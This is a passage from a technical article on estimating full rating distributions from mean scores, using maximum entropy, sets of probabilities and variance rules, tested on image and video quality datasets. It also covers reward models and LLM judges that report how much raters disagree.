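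The chance of a 1 doesn't belong to this class. If the analyst has good reasons for the starting weights, 0.048 is a well-defined guess, but nothing guarantees it. If the analyst has no such reasons and any weights are allowed, the answer is arbitrary, and Grünwald advises against using the method. As a compromise, he proposes that such an analyst give equal weight to each possible value of the score being averaged and predict only quantities that this score determines. On a form where "very good" and "perfect" both count as a 5, the analyst would give each of the five scores a weight of 0.2 and decline to estimate the chance of "perfect". The result no longer depends on how finely the form divides the top score. This makes the method consistent but not necessarily accurate, since a grader who counts four independent criteria could still give 1s far less often than the method predicts.

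Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, develops the idea into a general theory. A distribution is safe for a task if predictions based on it turn out as well as its user expects, whichever distribution in the set is true. He imagines every statistical analysis coming with a statement of the inferences it supports, though he admits his formalism is still too complicated for that. For an average of 4, such a statement could be short: the maximum-entropy distribution can be used for expected ratings and expected log loss, but its expected payoff of 0.52 for release shouldn't be relied on.

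### Sets of probabilities as beliefs

The statistician Peter Walley went further in 1991 and treated a range of probabilities as a legitimate state of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, a person's probability for an event has the bounds 0.8 and 0.9 if they would pay up to $0.80 for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens, and would sell that bet for $0.90 or more. They may be undecided about the prices in between or may never have considered them. Someone who knows only that ratings average 4 could charge $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if a rating is 1, but would have no reason to pay anything for that ticket.

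The bounds must be consistent with one another. A person who will pay $73 for a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens, and $28 for one that pays $100 if it doesn't, spends $101 and receives $100 either way. Bounds computed from the compatible set can't cause this kind of loss, because a single distribution in the set satisfies all of them at once.

Sets of distributions are attractive mainly because they separate two situations that a single probability treats alike. In the first, records show that 5% of ratings are 1s. In the second, the analyst knows only that p₁ lies between 0 and 0.25, and gets about 5% by maximising entropy. Both analysts would pay the same for a single bet, but only the second has much to gain from asking for the individual ratings. Sets also avoid the loss on the $100 ticket in Friedman and Shimony's argument. Before learning the expected rating, a person who keeps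 every distribution isn't committed to paying $20 for a ticket on a 3, so nobody can exploit such a commitment to make them buy at $20 and sell for less the next day.

Critics reply that such a person may hardly ever trade, and that under the worst-case rule they will withhold almost everything that could go wrong. In the example, they refuse to release a response because a quarter of the raters might have hated it, even if nobody has any evidence of such a split. A defender can answer that using a set of distributions doesn't require the worst-case rule. A less demanding rule excludes an option only if another option does better under every distribution in the set. Here it excludes neither release nor withholding, so the choice depends on other considerations. This rule avoids the excessive caution but leaves people without guidance in the cases where they want it. Shrinking the set is usually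 a better remedy, and it can take very little extra information, as the variance calculation shows.

### When learning widens the range

Updating a set of probability distributions can also make its predictions less precise, whatever the new information turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation. Suppose a team knows that 90% of ratings are 4s or 5s, and then learns that the next rater is using a phone. The team doesn't know how many raters use phones, or whether they rate higher or lower than others. If at most 10% of raters use phones, they could all be the ones who give low ratings. Updating every distribution in the set therefore widens the chance of a 4 or 5 from exactly 0.9 to anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the team learns that the rater is *not* using a phone.

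One reply is that the wide range correctly reflects what the team knows. The 0.9 was an average over two groups with unknown rates, and the team now needs the rate for one of them. More knowledge would narrow the range again. For example, if the team learned that half of all raters use phones, it would know that at least 80% of phone users give a 4 or 5, because low ratings make up only 10% of the total.

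Grünwald suggests that it may be better to ignore the phone and keep using 0.9. This is safe if the stakes don't depend on the device. Suppose the team can pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next rating is a 4 or 5. If it buys a ticket for every rater, it gains an average of $10 per ticket, as a probability of 0.9 implies, however phone users behave. But if another party chooses when to offer the ticket, and does so only when the rater is using a phone, the team could lose its $80 nearly every time.

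### Agents that plan for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning agents on these ideas. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a prior that includes the true environment or something close to it, which is unrealistic when the world is far more complicated than the agent and contains the agent itself. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses sets of distributions as its hypotheses, so a hypothesis such as "ratings average 4" can describe some features of the environment and leave the others open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff.

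The theory also changes how the agent updates. If the team in the phone example plans ahead, its best worst-case policy is to buy the $80 ticket for every rater, which guarantees an average gain of $10. But if it updates every distribution separately after seeing a phone, the worst case becomes a certain loss of $80, and it abandons the plan. Infra-Bayesianism also pairs each distribution with the payoff expected from the possibilities that the observation has ruled out, in this case raters without phones. If phone users are very harsh under a distribution, the other raters are generous under it, so the gains from them offset the loss. With this term included, the worst case for buying is still an average gain of $10, while refusing the ticket only for phone users could lead to an average loss of up to $8, so the team keeps to its plan.

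A drawback of this consistency is that what the agent does now depends on what it would have done in situations that didn't arise. The worst-case rule also makes the choice of hypotheses very important. An agent that rules out nothing has no reason to prefer any action, and one that rules out too much loses the protection the sets were meant to provide.

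## Testing reconstructed distributions against real ratings

To test a reconstructed distribution, we need to compare it with the individual ratings. In studies of image and video quality, researchers ask a group of people to rate each image or video from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and report the average, called the mean opinion score. A few studies also publish the individual ratings, which makes the comparison possible. In these studies, raters usually agree much more than maximum entropy predicts from the mean alone. Using the variance as well as the mean gives a good match for most items, but the reconstruction can still miss a group of dissatisfied raters.

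### How much raters agree

Companies that run video or phone services often want to know whether at least 95% of their users are satisfied. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016) argue in *QoE beyond the MOS* that this can't be determined from a mean rating, and that a large share of users often find the quality unacceptable even when the mean is 3 or more.

Maximum entropy usually overestimates the spread of real ratings. KonIQ-10k contains about 10,000 photographs that people rated online on a five-point scale. *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the average standard deviation of the ratings as 0.57 points. With equal starting weights and only the mean, maximum entropy gives a standard deviation of 1.41 for a photograph that averages 3 and 1.17 for one that averages 4. Both are more than twice the KonIQ-10k average,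 because equal weights don't account for all the raters having looked at the same photograph.

### Estimating the variance from similar items

If a study doesn't report the variance, we can estimate it from other items. In 2011, Hoßfeld and two colleagues proposed that, within one study, the variance of an item's ratings is a quadratic function of its mean m:

variance = a(5 − m)(m − 1)

The product (5 − m)(m − 1) is the highest variance possible at mean m, so the hypothesis is that every item's variance in the study is the same fraction *a* of its maximum. This fraction is 0 if raters always agree and 1 if they only choose 1 or 5. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (2016) estimates *a* by least squares, which amounts to plotting the items' observed variances against their maximum variances and fitting a line through the origin.

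The fitted value differs between studies. *From QoS Distributions to QoE Distributions* (2020) uses 0.25 for the quality of web browsing, and *ARIQA-3DS* (2026) finds 0.371 for augmented-reality images. The table shows what each value implies for a response with an average rating of 4 when maximum entropy determines everything about the distribution except its mean and variance.

| Source of the variance | Variance | Chance of a 1 |
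|---|---|---|
| None (mean and equal starting weights only) | 1.37 | 0.048 |
| Augmented-reality study, a = 0.371 | 1.11 | 0.024 |
| Web-browsing studies, a = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.004 |

A rating of 1 is one-twelfth as likely in the last row as in the first. The last row nearly matches the earlier example of a grader who counts four independent criteria. That grader's ratings follow a binomial distribution, whose variance is exactly a quarter of the maximum.

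*From QoS Distributions to QoE Distributions* completes the reconstruction with a beta distribution instead of maximum entropy. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves on a bounded scale, and the hypothesis fixes the sum of their two parameters at 1/a − 1. For a = 0.25 and a mean of 4, the parameters are 2.25 and 0.75.

The advantage of this approach is that it estimates the missing variance from experience with similar items, not from indifference between the five ratings. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, do something similar for speech and video tests. They estimate limits on how closely any algorithm could match the mean ratings. These limits depend on how much raters disagree, but some large tests don't publish the variance, so Pieper and Voran borrow it from other tests or calculate it from a binomial model of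 the raters. In 18 tests with known variances, the limits from the binomial model agreed very well with those from the data. This supports the model's variances on average, but is little evidence of how often raters give a 1.

The hypothesis can also fail. AVA is a collection of about 255,000 photographs from online contests, rated from 1 to 10. *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) reports that AVA's raters disagree most about photographs with very high or very low means, where the quadratic rule predicts the least disagreement. One example in the paper has a mean of 6.36 and a standard deviation of 1.04, so its variance is 6% of the maximum possible for that mean. Another has a mean of 2.62 and a standard deviation of 2.15, which puts its variance at 39% of the maximum, so no single value of a fits both. Talebi and Milanfar chose these photographs to illustrate a contrast, but the general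 pattern suggests that a rule for technical quality may not apply to matters of taste.

### When both the mean and the variance are known

Saupe, Rusek and colleagues (2024) carried out the most direct test of maximum entropy in *Maximum entropy and quantized metric models for absolute category ratings*. They compared six models, each with two adjustable parameters, on the 10,073 photographs in KonIQ-10k, with about 107 ratings each, and 864 videos rated in a laboratory, with 24 ratings each. Four of the models treat perceived quality as a continuous quantity divided into five intervals, one for each rating, and differ in whether that quantity follows a normal, logistic, beta or logit-logistic distribution. The fifth is the maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and variance, and the sixth, the generalised score distribution, is a modified binomial.

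For each item, Saupe and colleagues chose the parameters that made the observed ratings most probable. The fitted maximum-entropy distribution has exactly the mean and variance of the observed ratings, so this tests reconstruction from those two figures. They then used a G-test to measure how far the observed counts were from the counts each model predicted. If a model is correct and the sample is large, the test should reject it for about 5% of items, and the average G statistic should be about 2.

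| Model | Photographs rejected | Average G, photographs | Videos rejected | Average G, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-logistic | 3.2% | 1.69 | 3.0% | 1.48 |
| Maximum entropy | 5.9% | 1.79 | 3.6% | 1.26 |
| Normal | 7.3% | 1.90 | 4.3% | 1.24 |
| Beta | 7.6% | 1.91 | 3.2% | 1.24 |
| Logistic | 5.1% | 1.97 | 2.8% | 1.40 |
| Generalised score distribution | 27.7% | 4.43 | 2.1% | 1.47 |

Maximum entropy does well on both datasets, although only the logit-logistic model stays below 5% on the photographs. Maximum entropy exceeds 5% there by 0.9 percentage points, a difference that is too large to be chance with 10,073 photographs but small in practice.

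The ranking changes between the datasets, and Saupe and colleagues don't explain why. The logit-logistic model has the lowest average G on the photographs and the highest on the videos. Sample size may be part of the reason. A misfit that shows up in 107 ratings can go unnoticed in 24, and if a video receives only 3s, 4s and 5s, almost any two-parameter model can match the counts closely. All six averages for the videos are well below 2, which suggests that the test is too lenient with so few ratings. The three best averages for the videos also differ by only 0.02, and each has a margin of error of about 0.12. Differences in the datasets' content and in how the researchers recruited raters may also contribute to the change in ranking.

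These results don't support reconstructing a distribution from its mean alone, because Saupe and colleagues gave every model the spread of the actual ratings as well as their mean. For a photograph with an average of 3 and the typical standard deviation of 0.57, the mean-only reconstruction would give each of the five ratings a probability of 0.2, although most of the actual ratings would be 3s.

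Saupe and colleagues also tested predictions of ratings held out of the fit, but only for the logit-logistic model and the generalised score distribution. After 20 ratings of a photograph, the largest error in any rating's predicted frequency averaged 0.090 for the logit-logistic model and 0.096 for the sample frequencies. Collecting about two extra ratings would give the same improvement. A smooth model helps because it gives some probability to ratings that happen not to occur in a small sample.

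### Training on a reconstruction

Some developers train models on reconstructed distributions. NIMA, an image-rating network from Google Research, gives a probability for each of ten possible scores. The AVA dataset includes the actual distribution of ratings for each image, so Talebi and Milanfar could train the network on it directly. The TID2013 and LIVE datasets report only a mean and a standard deviation for each image, so the researchers used maximum entropy to reconstruct the distributions and trained the network on those.

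"NIMA: Neural Image Assessment" measures the network's accuracy by the average gap between the predicted and target cumulative distributions, which give the probability of each score or anything lower. The best version of NIMA had a gap of 0.050 on AVA, where the targets are real ratings, and 0.054 on TID2013, where the targets are reconstructed. The TID2013 result therefore shows that the network learned to reproduce the reconstruction, and it would be the same if the reconstruction were wrong for every image.

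Published figures can also be unsuitable for reconstruction. A score in TID2013 is the number of times an image wins in nine comparisons with other images, so it is a whole number from 0 to 9. One image has a mean of 5.47 and a reported standard deviation of 0.11. But whole numbers with a mean of 5.47 have a standard deviation of at least √(0.47 × 0.53), or about 0.50, so no distribution of scores fits both figures. The 0.11 may describe the uncertainty of the mean instead of the spread of the scores. Confusing the two makes raters seem far more unanimous than they were, so this is worth checking before reconstructing a distribution.

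DeQA-Score (You et al.) trains a language model that can process images to match probabilities derived from a normal distribution instead of maximum entropy. The method takes a normal curve with the mean and variance of the human ratings, divides it into five intervals centred on 1 to 5, and adjusts the probabilities slightly so that they sum to 1 and give the right mean. An earlier method, Q-Align, trained on a single level such as "good" for each image. Switching to the five probabilities raised the correlation with the mean human rating on KonIQ-10k from 0.945 to 0.954.

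DeQA-Score also predicts the spread much better than Q-Align does. But You et al. measured this against the normal curve with the human mean and variance, not against the individual ratings, so the comparison can't show whether the model would recognise an image that most people like and a few hate.

One of their training datasets, PIPAL, has no variances because its scores come from comparisons between pairs of images. You and colleagues set its standard deviation to 20% of the score range, based on averages of 15% to 22% in three other datasets. This is also an estimate from experience, but it ignores the mean. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gives every image a standard deviation of 0.8, which is impossible for means above about 4.83 or below 1.17. The quadratic rule avoids this problem because its variance shrinks to zero at both ends of the scale.

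### How polarised ratings defeat a smooth reconstruction

Even the correct mean and variance can be misleading. If a third of raters give a chatbot's response a 2 and the rest give it a 5, the mean is 4 and the variance is 2.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Maximum entropy from the mean | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.261 | 0.459 |
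| Maximum entropy from the mean and variance | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.157 | 0.575 |

Adding the variance makes the estimate for a 1 worse. Maximum entropy can then place a cluster at each end of the scale, but it can't place clusters at 2 and 5 with nothing at 1, so it puts much of the low cluster on 1, where there are no actual ratings. If a 1 means $1,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, the team would now expect $118 of harm per response and buy the $100 safeguard.

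Even if a variance rule based on similar items describes typical items well, it can make a team overconfident about an unusual item and give worse estimates than the mean alone. Suppose a quarter of raters give a 1 and the rest give a 5. If the team knew that the variance was 3, the highest possible at this mean, it could recover the distribution exactly. If it instead assumes a = 0.25 from other studies, it estimates the chance of a 1 at 0.004 instead of 0.25. The mean-only estimate of 0.048 is also far too low, but closer.

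It is hard to say how often the shape of real ratings differs this much from a smooth curve, because most items have few ratings. Faridee and Gamper (2022), in *Predicting score distribution to improve non-intrusive speech quality estimation*, used ratings of 419,836 speech recordings. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a recording's ratings are, ranged from −1.75 to 1.75. But three quarters of the recordings had only five ratings, and with so few, one low rating can produce a large skewness. For example, four 4s and one 1 give −1.5.

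Polarised ratings are a particular concern with offensive or hateful text. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, measure polarisation with an opposition index:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings at the low end, in the middle and at the high end of the scale. The index is 1 if half the raters are at each end, and 0 if either end is empty. If we count 1s and 2s as low and 4s and 5s as high, the index is 0.67 for the actual ratings in the table, but only 0.35 for the reconstruction from their mean and variance.

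Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict the distribution of ratings from the text alone, using three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The predicted variances correlated with the actual ones at about 0.3 to 0.45. The most polarised texts had an index near 1, but the models predicted an index of only about 0.4 for them.

Some of this underestimation is reasonable. Suppose 30% of all people would call a text offensive. The true index is 0.6, but about 26% of the time four raters will split two against two, giving an index of 1. A good model should predict a value below 1 for such a text. Zhang and Çöltekin mention this kind of noise as a possible cause, along with the small number of highly polarised texts and differences between raters that the text doesn't reveal. Whatever the cause, a predicted distribution that looks moderate is weak evidence that raters agree.

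### Checking a reconstruction

Someone who plans to use reconstructed distributions should first test them on items with full ratings:

1. Collect many ratings for a random sample of the items of interest, from the same kind of raters.
2. Divide each item's ratings into two halves at random. Calculate the mean from the first half, along with the variance if it will be available in practice.
3. Reconstruct the distribution from those figures alone. Estimate any other quantity, such as a or the starting weights, from different items.
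4. Compare the reconstruction with the second half of the ratings, using log loss, the distance between cumulative distributions, and the frequency of the ratings that matter most.

The test items should resemble the items of interest because a method that works for photographs may fail for chatbot responses. One part of the ratings should supply the mean and another should test the reconstruction, because using the same ratings for both gives the reconstruction an unfair advantage.

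Log loss needs a comparison to be informative. In the table above, the reconstruction from the mean and variance has an average log loss of 1.80 bits. As with the mean alone, this is exactly the loss its user would expect, so it doesn't reveal the error by itself. Someone who knew the actual frequencies would have a loss of 0.92 bits. In practice, the tester can compare the reconstruction with the frequencies in the first half of the ratings, after giving a small probability to any rating that didn't occur there to keep the loss finite.

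The distance between two cumulative distributions is the sum of the gaps between them at each rating. The sum is larger for mistaking a 5 for a 1 than for mistaking a 2 for a 1, which reflects how serious each error is. In the example, the distance is 0.51 rating points for the mean-only reconstruction and 0.42 once we add the variance. Adding the variance improves the overall shape but moves the estimated chance of a 1 further from the truth, so the tester should also check the tail frequencies directly.

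Testing tail frequencies requires a lot of data. If 5% of ratings are 1s, the share of 1s among 24 ratings of one video has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so a single video provides almost no evidence. Pooling 24 ratings from each of 200 similar videos reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points. But a pooled frequency can be right even if the reconstruction is wrong for every video, for instance if all the 1s come from a few polarised videos. The tester should therefore also group the videos by their predicted chance of a 1 and compare the predicted and actual frequencies in each group, then do the same for the videos whose raters disagreed most in the first half.

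## Training reward models and judges to report a spread

A developer can train a model to predict the distribution of ratings instead of reconstructing it from an average. How well this works depends mostly on the training data. Reward models usually learn from pooled comparisons between pairs of responses, which contain little information about how much people disagree. Newer designs output a distribution, but several learn from the same kind of comparisons or from one rating per response, so the spread they output may not reflect differences of opinion.

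### What the usual reward model learns

To train a reward model, developers often collect comparisons instead of ratings. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each response y a reward r(y), and sets the probability that y beats another response y′ to

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

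Training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all comparisons. A response with a reward 1 point higher than another's should win 73% of the time, and one with a reward 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on differences in reward. A reward of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, unlike a rating of 4.

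The loss also treats all annotators as one person. Suppose half of them prefer response A to B by 4 points and the other half prefer B by as much. The first group chooses A 98% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so A wins 50% of all comparisons. A would also win 50% if every annotator were indifferent, so the model gives A and B equal rewards in both cases.

If each annotator votes only once, collecting more votes doesn't show whether opinion is split or the annotators are indifferent, because either way the next annotator from a large pool is equally likely to choose A or B. When the same annotators judge the pair again, they repeat their choice about 96% of the time if opinion is split, but only 50% of the time if they are indifferent (provided they don't just remember their first answer). To detect the split, the developer therefore needs to know who made each choice.

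### Pooling and the Borda count

Pooled comparisons can also favour the response that is worse on average. Suppose three quarters of annotators prefer A by 1 point and the rest prefer B by 10 points, perhaps because A would harm them. A wins about 55% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although B is better on average by 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points. The rate at which an annotator chooses B cannot exceed 100%, so a preference of 10 points has hardly more influence than one of 4.

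Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that a reward model with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, as Dong, Yu and Poupart recount in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). The Borda count, a voting rule, here ranks each response by its average win rate against all the others. When annotators differ in ways that the data don't record, this ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

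The rule follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. If all pairs are equally common and each response can have any reward, then for every response y

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ (share of annotators' choices in which y beats y′),

where both sums run over all responses y′, and y against itself counts as 1/2. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher reward.

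Matching each response's observed average win rate is a constraint on averages, like the mean constraint on ratings. The Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest total entropy of all pairwise probabilities that satisfy this constraint, and the rewards are the Lagrange multipliers. The usual reward model is therefore a maximum-entropy reconstruction that keeps each response's average win rate and discards all other information in the comparisons.

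For example, a single reward per response cannot represent cycles in a group's preferences. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, although every annotator is consistent. Dong and colleagues use this cycle to show that no reward can fit all three comparisons, because each win rate requires a reward difference of log 2, but the differences around a loop must add up to zero. Each response wins half its comparisons on average, so the model gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

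Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first arises because the model calculates rewards from features of the responses, so responses with identical features must have identical rewards. The second arises because no reward fits the pooled preferences. Richer features reduce the first part but can expose more cycles in the preferences. In the example, features that can't distinguish A from C lead to the same total loss as features that separate all three responses, but for different reasons.

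In the experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Limited data or imperfect training probably contributed to this result, which the division of the loss doesn't fully explain. A reward model can ignore extra features, so they wouldn't raise the loss if data were unlimited and training were perfect.

### Disagreement, model uncertainty and random answers

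A reported "spread" can refer to at least three quantities, and each requires different data:

| Source of spread | Example | Data that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among people | Some raters give a response a 5 and others give it a 2 | Ratings of the same response by several people |
| The reward model's uncertainty about its estimate | The training data contain few similar responses | Predictions from several models trained separately, checked against new ratings |
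| Randomness in generating an answer | A chatbot answers the same prompt well on some attempts and badly on others | Separate ratings of several answers to the same prompt |

Annotators can disagree widely: *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a well-known set of comparisons from Anthropic, where guessing would give 50%. More training data can't remove this disagreement, although it can help the reward model estimate its size more precisely. Researchers often call noise in the labels aleatoric uncertainty and the model's uncertainty from limited data epistemic uncertainty.

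Confusing these spreads can lead to the wrong fix. Suppose a chatbot's ratings on one prompt are half 3s and half 5s. If the chatbot gave answers of varying quality and raters agreed about each one, choosing the better answer would earn a 5 from everyone. If the raters all saw the same answer and disagreed about it, more answers like it would still leave half of them dissatisfied.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

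The simplest extension of a reward model gives it two outputs for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model, called PURM, on ordinary comparisons. The model treats the rewards of two responses as independent draws from normal distributions. The difference between the rewards then has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², and the predicted win probability is the average of the logistic function σ over that distribution. A larger spread moves the prediction towards 50%. If the means are 2 points apart, the response with the higher mean has an 88% predicted chance of winning when there is no spread, but about 73% when both standard deviations are 2.

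The win rate for one pair doesn't determine the spread, because 73% also fits a gap of 1 point with no spread. If the win rate is 50%, the means must be equal but the standard deviations can be anything. PURM therefore can't distinguish evenly split annotators from indifferent ones using that pair alone. It can learn about spread only by combining comparisons, for instance if a response loses surprisingly often to much worse ones.

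Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four public sets of comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known preferred response:

| Model | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 82.9% | 0.492 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 0.468 |
| Average of five Bradley-Terry models | 84.8% | 0.466 |

PURM comes close to the five-model average with about a fifth of the compute. But on the difficult chat questions its accuracy was 50.2%, no better than chance, and its log loss was 1.02. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a log loss of 0.69, so PURM was badly overconfident on these questions.

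Sun and colleagues measure a response's uncertainty by how much its reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, rather than using the standard deviation directly. Each overlap ranges from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions, and they take the average. When they swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of the training pairs, this average rose until about half were swapped and then fell, as it should. It was also higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary English chat. Two ensemble methods showed neither pattern clearly.

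These tests don't show that PURM measures disagreement among people. If half the labels are swapped at random, the mean rewards should move closer together, which increases the overlap even if the standard deviations stay the same. For the same reason, a response with a typical reward has higher uncertainty than one with an extreme reward and the same standard deviation.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models that differ in their random starting values, training samples or final layers. Its reward is the average of their predictions, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation. This standard deviation measures how much the models' predictions differ, which is not what PURM's standard deviation measures. If annotators split evenly between responses A and B and there are plenty of comparisons, every model learns to give A and B equal rewards, so the ensemble's uncertainty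 is close to zero even though people disagree about which response is better.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate this kind of uncertainty, including ensembles and Bayesian methods that approximate the uncertainty in a single model's weights with a normal distribution. Each method produces a reward with an upper and a lower bound, and the bounds on two rewards imply bounds on the win probability. For example, rewards of 1.5 ± 0.5 and 0 ± 0.5 differ by 0.5 to 2.5 points, so the first response should win between 62% and 92% of the time.

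RewardUQ evaluates accuracy and calibration separately. Predictions are well calibrated if, among pairs where the model gives a response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins about 80% of the time. The calibration score penalises bounds only when they exclude the observed frequency, so a model could get a perfect calibration score by always giving a range from 0% to 100%. RewardUQ therefore also raises a model's score for confident correct predictions and lowers it for confident wrong ones. The model's size and starting point affected performance most, and much earlier work would have benefited from starting with a language model already tuned for reward modelling. The choice between uncertainty methods may therefore matter less than the choice of base model.

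### Adjusting for individual raters

Some of the spread in ratings comes from how people use the scale. Two raters may have the same opinion of a response, but one calls it a 4 and the other a 5. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a straight line for each rater j:

score = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ + noise.

The offset βⱼ is higher for generous raters, and the slope αⱼ is higher for raters who use more of the scale. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each rater's estimates towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across raters and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. If τ² is 1 and V is 3, that weight is 1/4.

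Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset in which identified people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The root-mean-square error was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with PEBS. Most of the improvement over the common line remained when Raj shuffled the rewards, so it came from knowing who tends to give high scores, not from better use of the reward. Demographic data couldn't replace the rater's identity. Among six characteristics, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. When Raj trained three Llama-type reward models to score coherence, the PEBS correction made two of them worse.

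PEBS left the accuracy of predicted preferences at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope can't change the order of two responses. The log loss on the same comparisons fell by 5.7%, with most of the gain coming from a minority of raters. If A has a higher reward than B, PEBS predicts that every rater with a positive slope prefers A, so it can describe generous and harsh raters but not raters with opposite preferences.

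### Distributions with several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't describe the ratings of a response that most raters love and some hate. A categorical head, which assigns a probability to each score, can have several peaks, but for a continuous score it is only as precise as its categories. A quantile head predicts selected percentiles. To learn the 10th percentile q, it minimises a loss of 0.1 × (rating − q) for ratings above q and 0.9 × (q − rating) for ratings below it. The average loss is lowest when a tenth of the ratings are below q. Wang and colleagues point out that the predicted percentiles can be in the wrong order and that the extreme ones are unstable.

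Both designs need individual ratings. If each response's only label is its average rating, the categorical head learns to predict that average with certainty, and all the predicted percentiles move towards it.

Wang and colleagues propose a diffusion reward model that doesn't assume a fixed shape for the distribution of rewards. A frozen language model first converts the prompt and response into a vector. A small network then starts from a random number and uses the vector to remove noise in several steps, which produces a reward. Repeating this with new random numbers gives a sample of rewards that can cluster around any number of values. During training, the developers add noise to known rewards and train the network to predict that noise.

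One version was trained on 569,000 examples with scores for some of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Across five benchmarks, it matched or beat two models that used the same data and base model, one with a single-number output and one with a quantile head. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the better response. Wang and colleagues also compared the model's samples with repeated human annotations. The samples had more peaks where annotators disagreed more, which is better evidence that the distributions are informative.

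Another version learned from 273,000 comparisons without scores, so the developers invented targets of 0.5 for the winner of each pair and −0.5 for the loser. These targets can produce two peaks even if all the annotators agree, because similar responses can beat weak opponents and lose to strong ones. The heights of the peaks reflect the win rate, but their positions come from the invented targets. An additional Bradley-Terry loss helps to rank the responses but doesn't supply the missing scores.

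*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with generated images. It trains a large model to reason about an image and predict a distribution of scores, then trains a smaller model to produce the same distribution without the reasoning. The large model agreed with people's preferences between images 89.6% of the time, and the small one 88.6%. But most training images have just one score, so the model has to infer the spread from similar images. If 5% of similar images get a 1, the scores don't show whether each image has a 5% chance of a 1 or one image in twenty would always get a 1.

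The test images do have several ratings each, but Jin and colleagues drop the highest and lowest before computing the target distribution. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but it can also remove people who disagree. For instance, ratings of 1, 5, 5 and 5 become two 5s, which raises the average from 4 to 5 and removes the only sign that anyone disliked the image.

### Score distributions from model judges

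A model judge can provide a distribution without any extra training. A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the prompt ends where the rating belongs, the logits z₁ to z₅ for the tokens "1" to "5" give the probabilities

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₅)).

The simplest way to get a score from a judge is to take its most likely token, but this discards most of the distribution. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45 to the scores 1 through 5 for one response, and 0, 0, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25 for another. The most likely score is 5 for the first response and 4 for the second, but the first has the lower mean, 4.0 compared with 4.2.

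*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares two rules for choosing the better response, using either the mean of a judge's score distribution or its most likely score. It tests four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot responses. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, mainly because it rarely produces ties. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, the most likely scores were tied for 17% of pairs, and the means picked the right response in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking the ties adds about 3.7 percentage points, nearly the whole difference in accuracy between the two rules.

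Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score narrowed the distribution. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from 0.8 to 0.3 points on the original scale. The accuracy of the mean fell slightly for GPT-4o, from 88.0% to 87.4%, and from 79.3% to 72.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. But reasoning helped the smaller judges when they chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one.

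Reasoning may narrow the distribution without resolving the judge's uncertainty. Once the judge has written that an answer contains a serious error, a low score is almost certain, but on another attempt it might not have mentioned the error. Wang and colleagues used only one explanation per judgement, so their distributions leave out the variation between explanations. Sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting distributions would include this variation.

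### Matching human ratings

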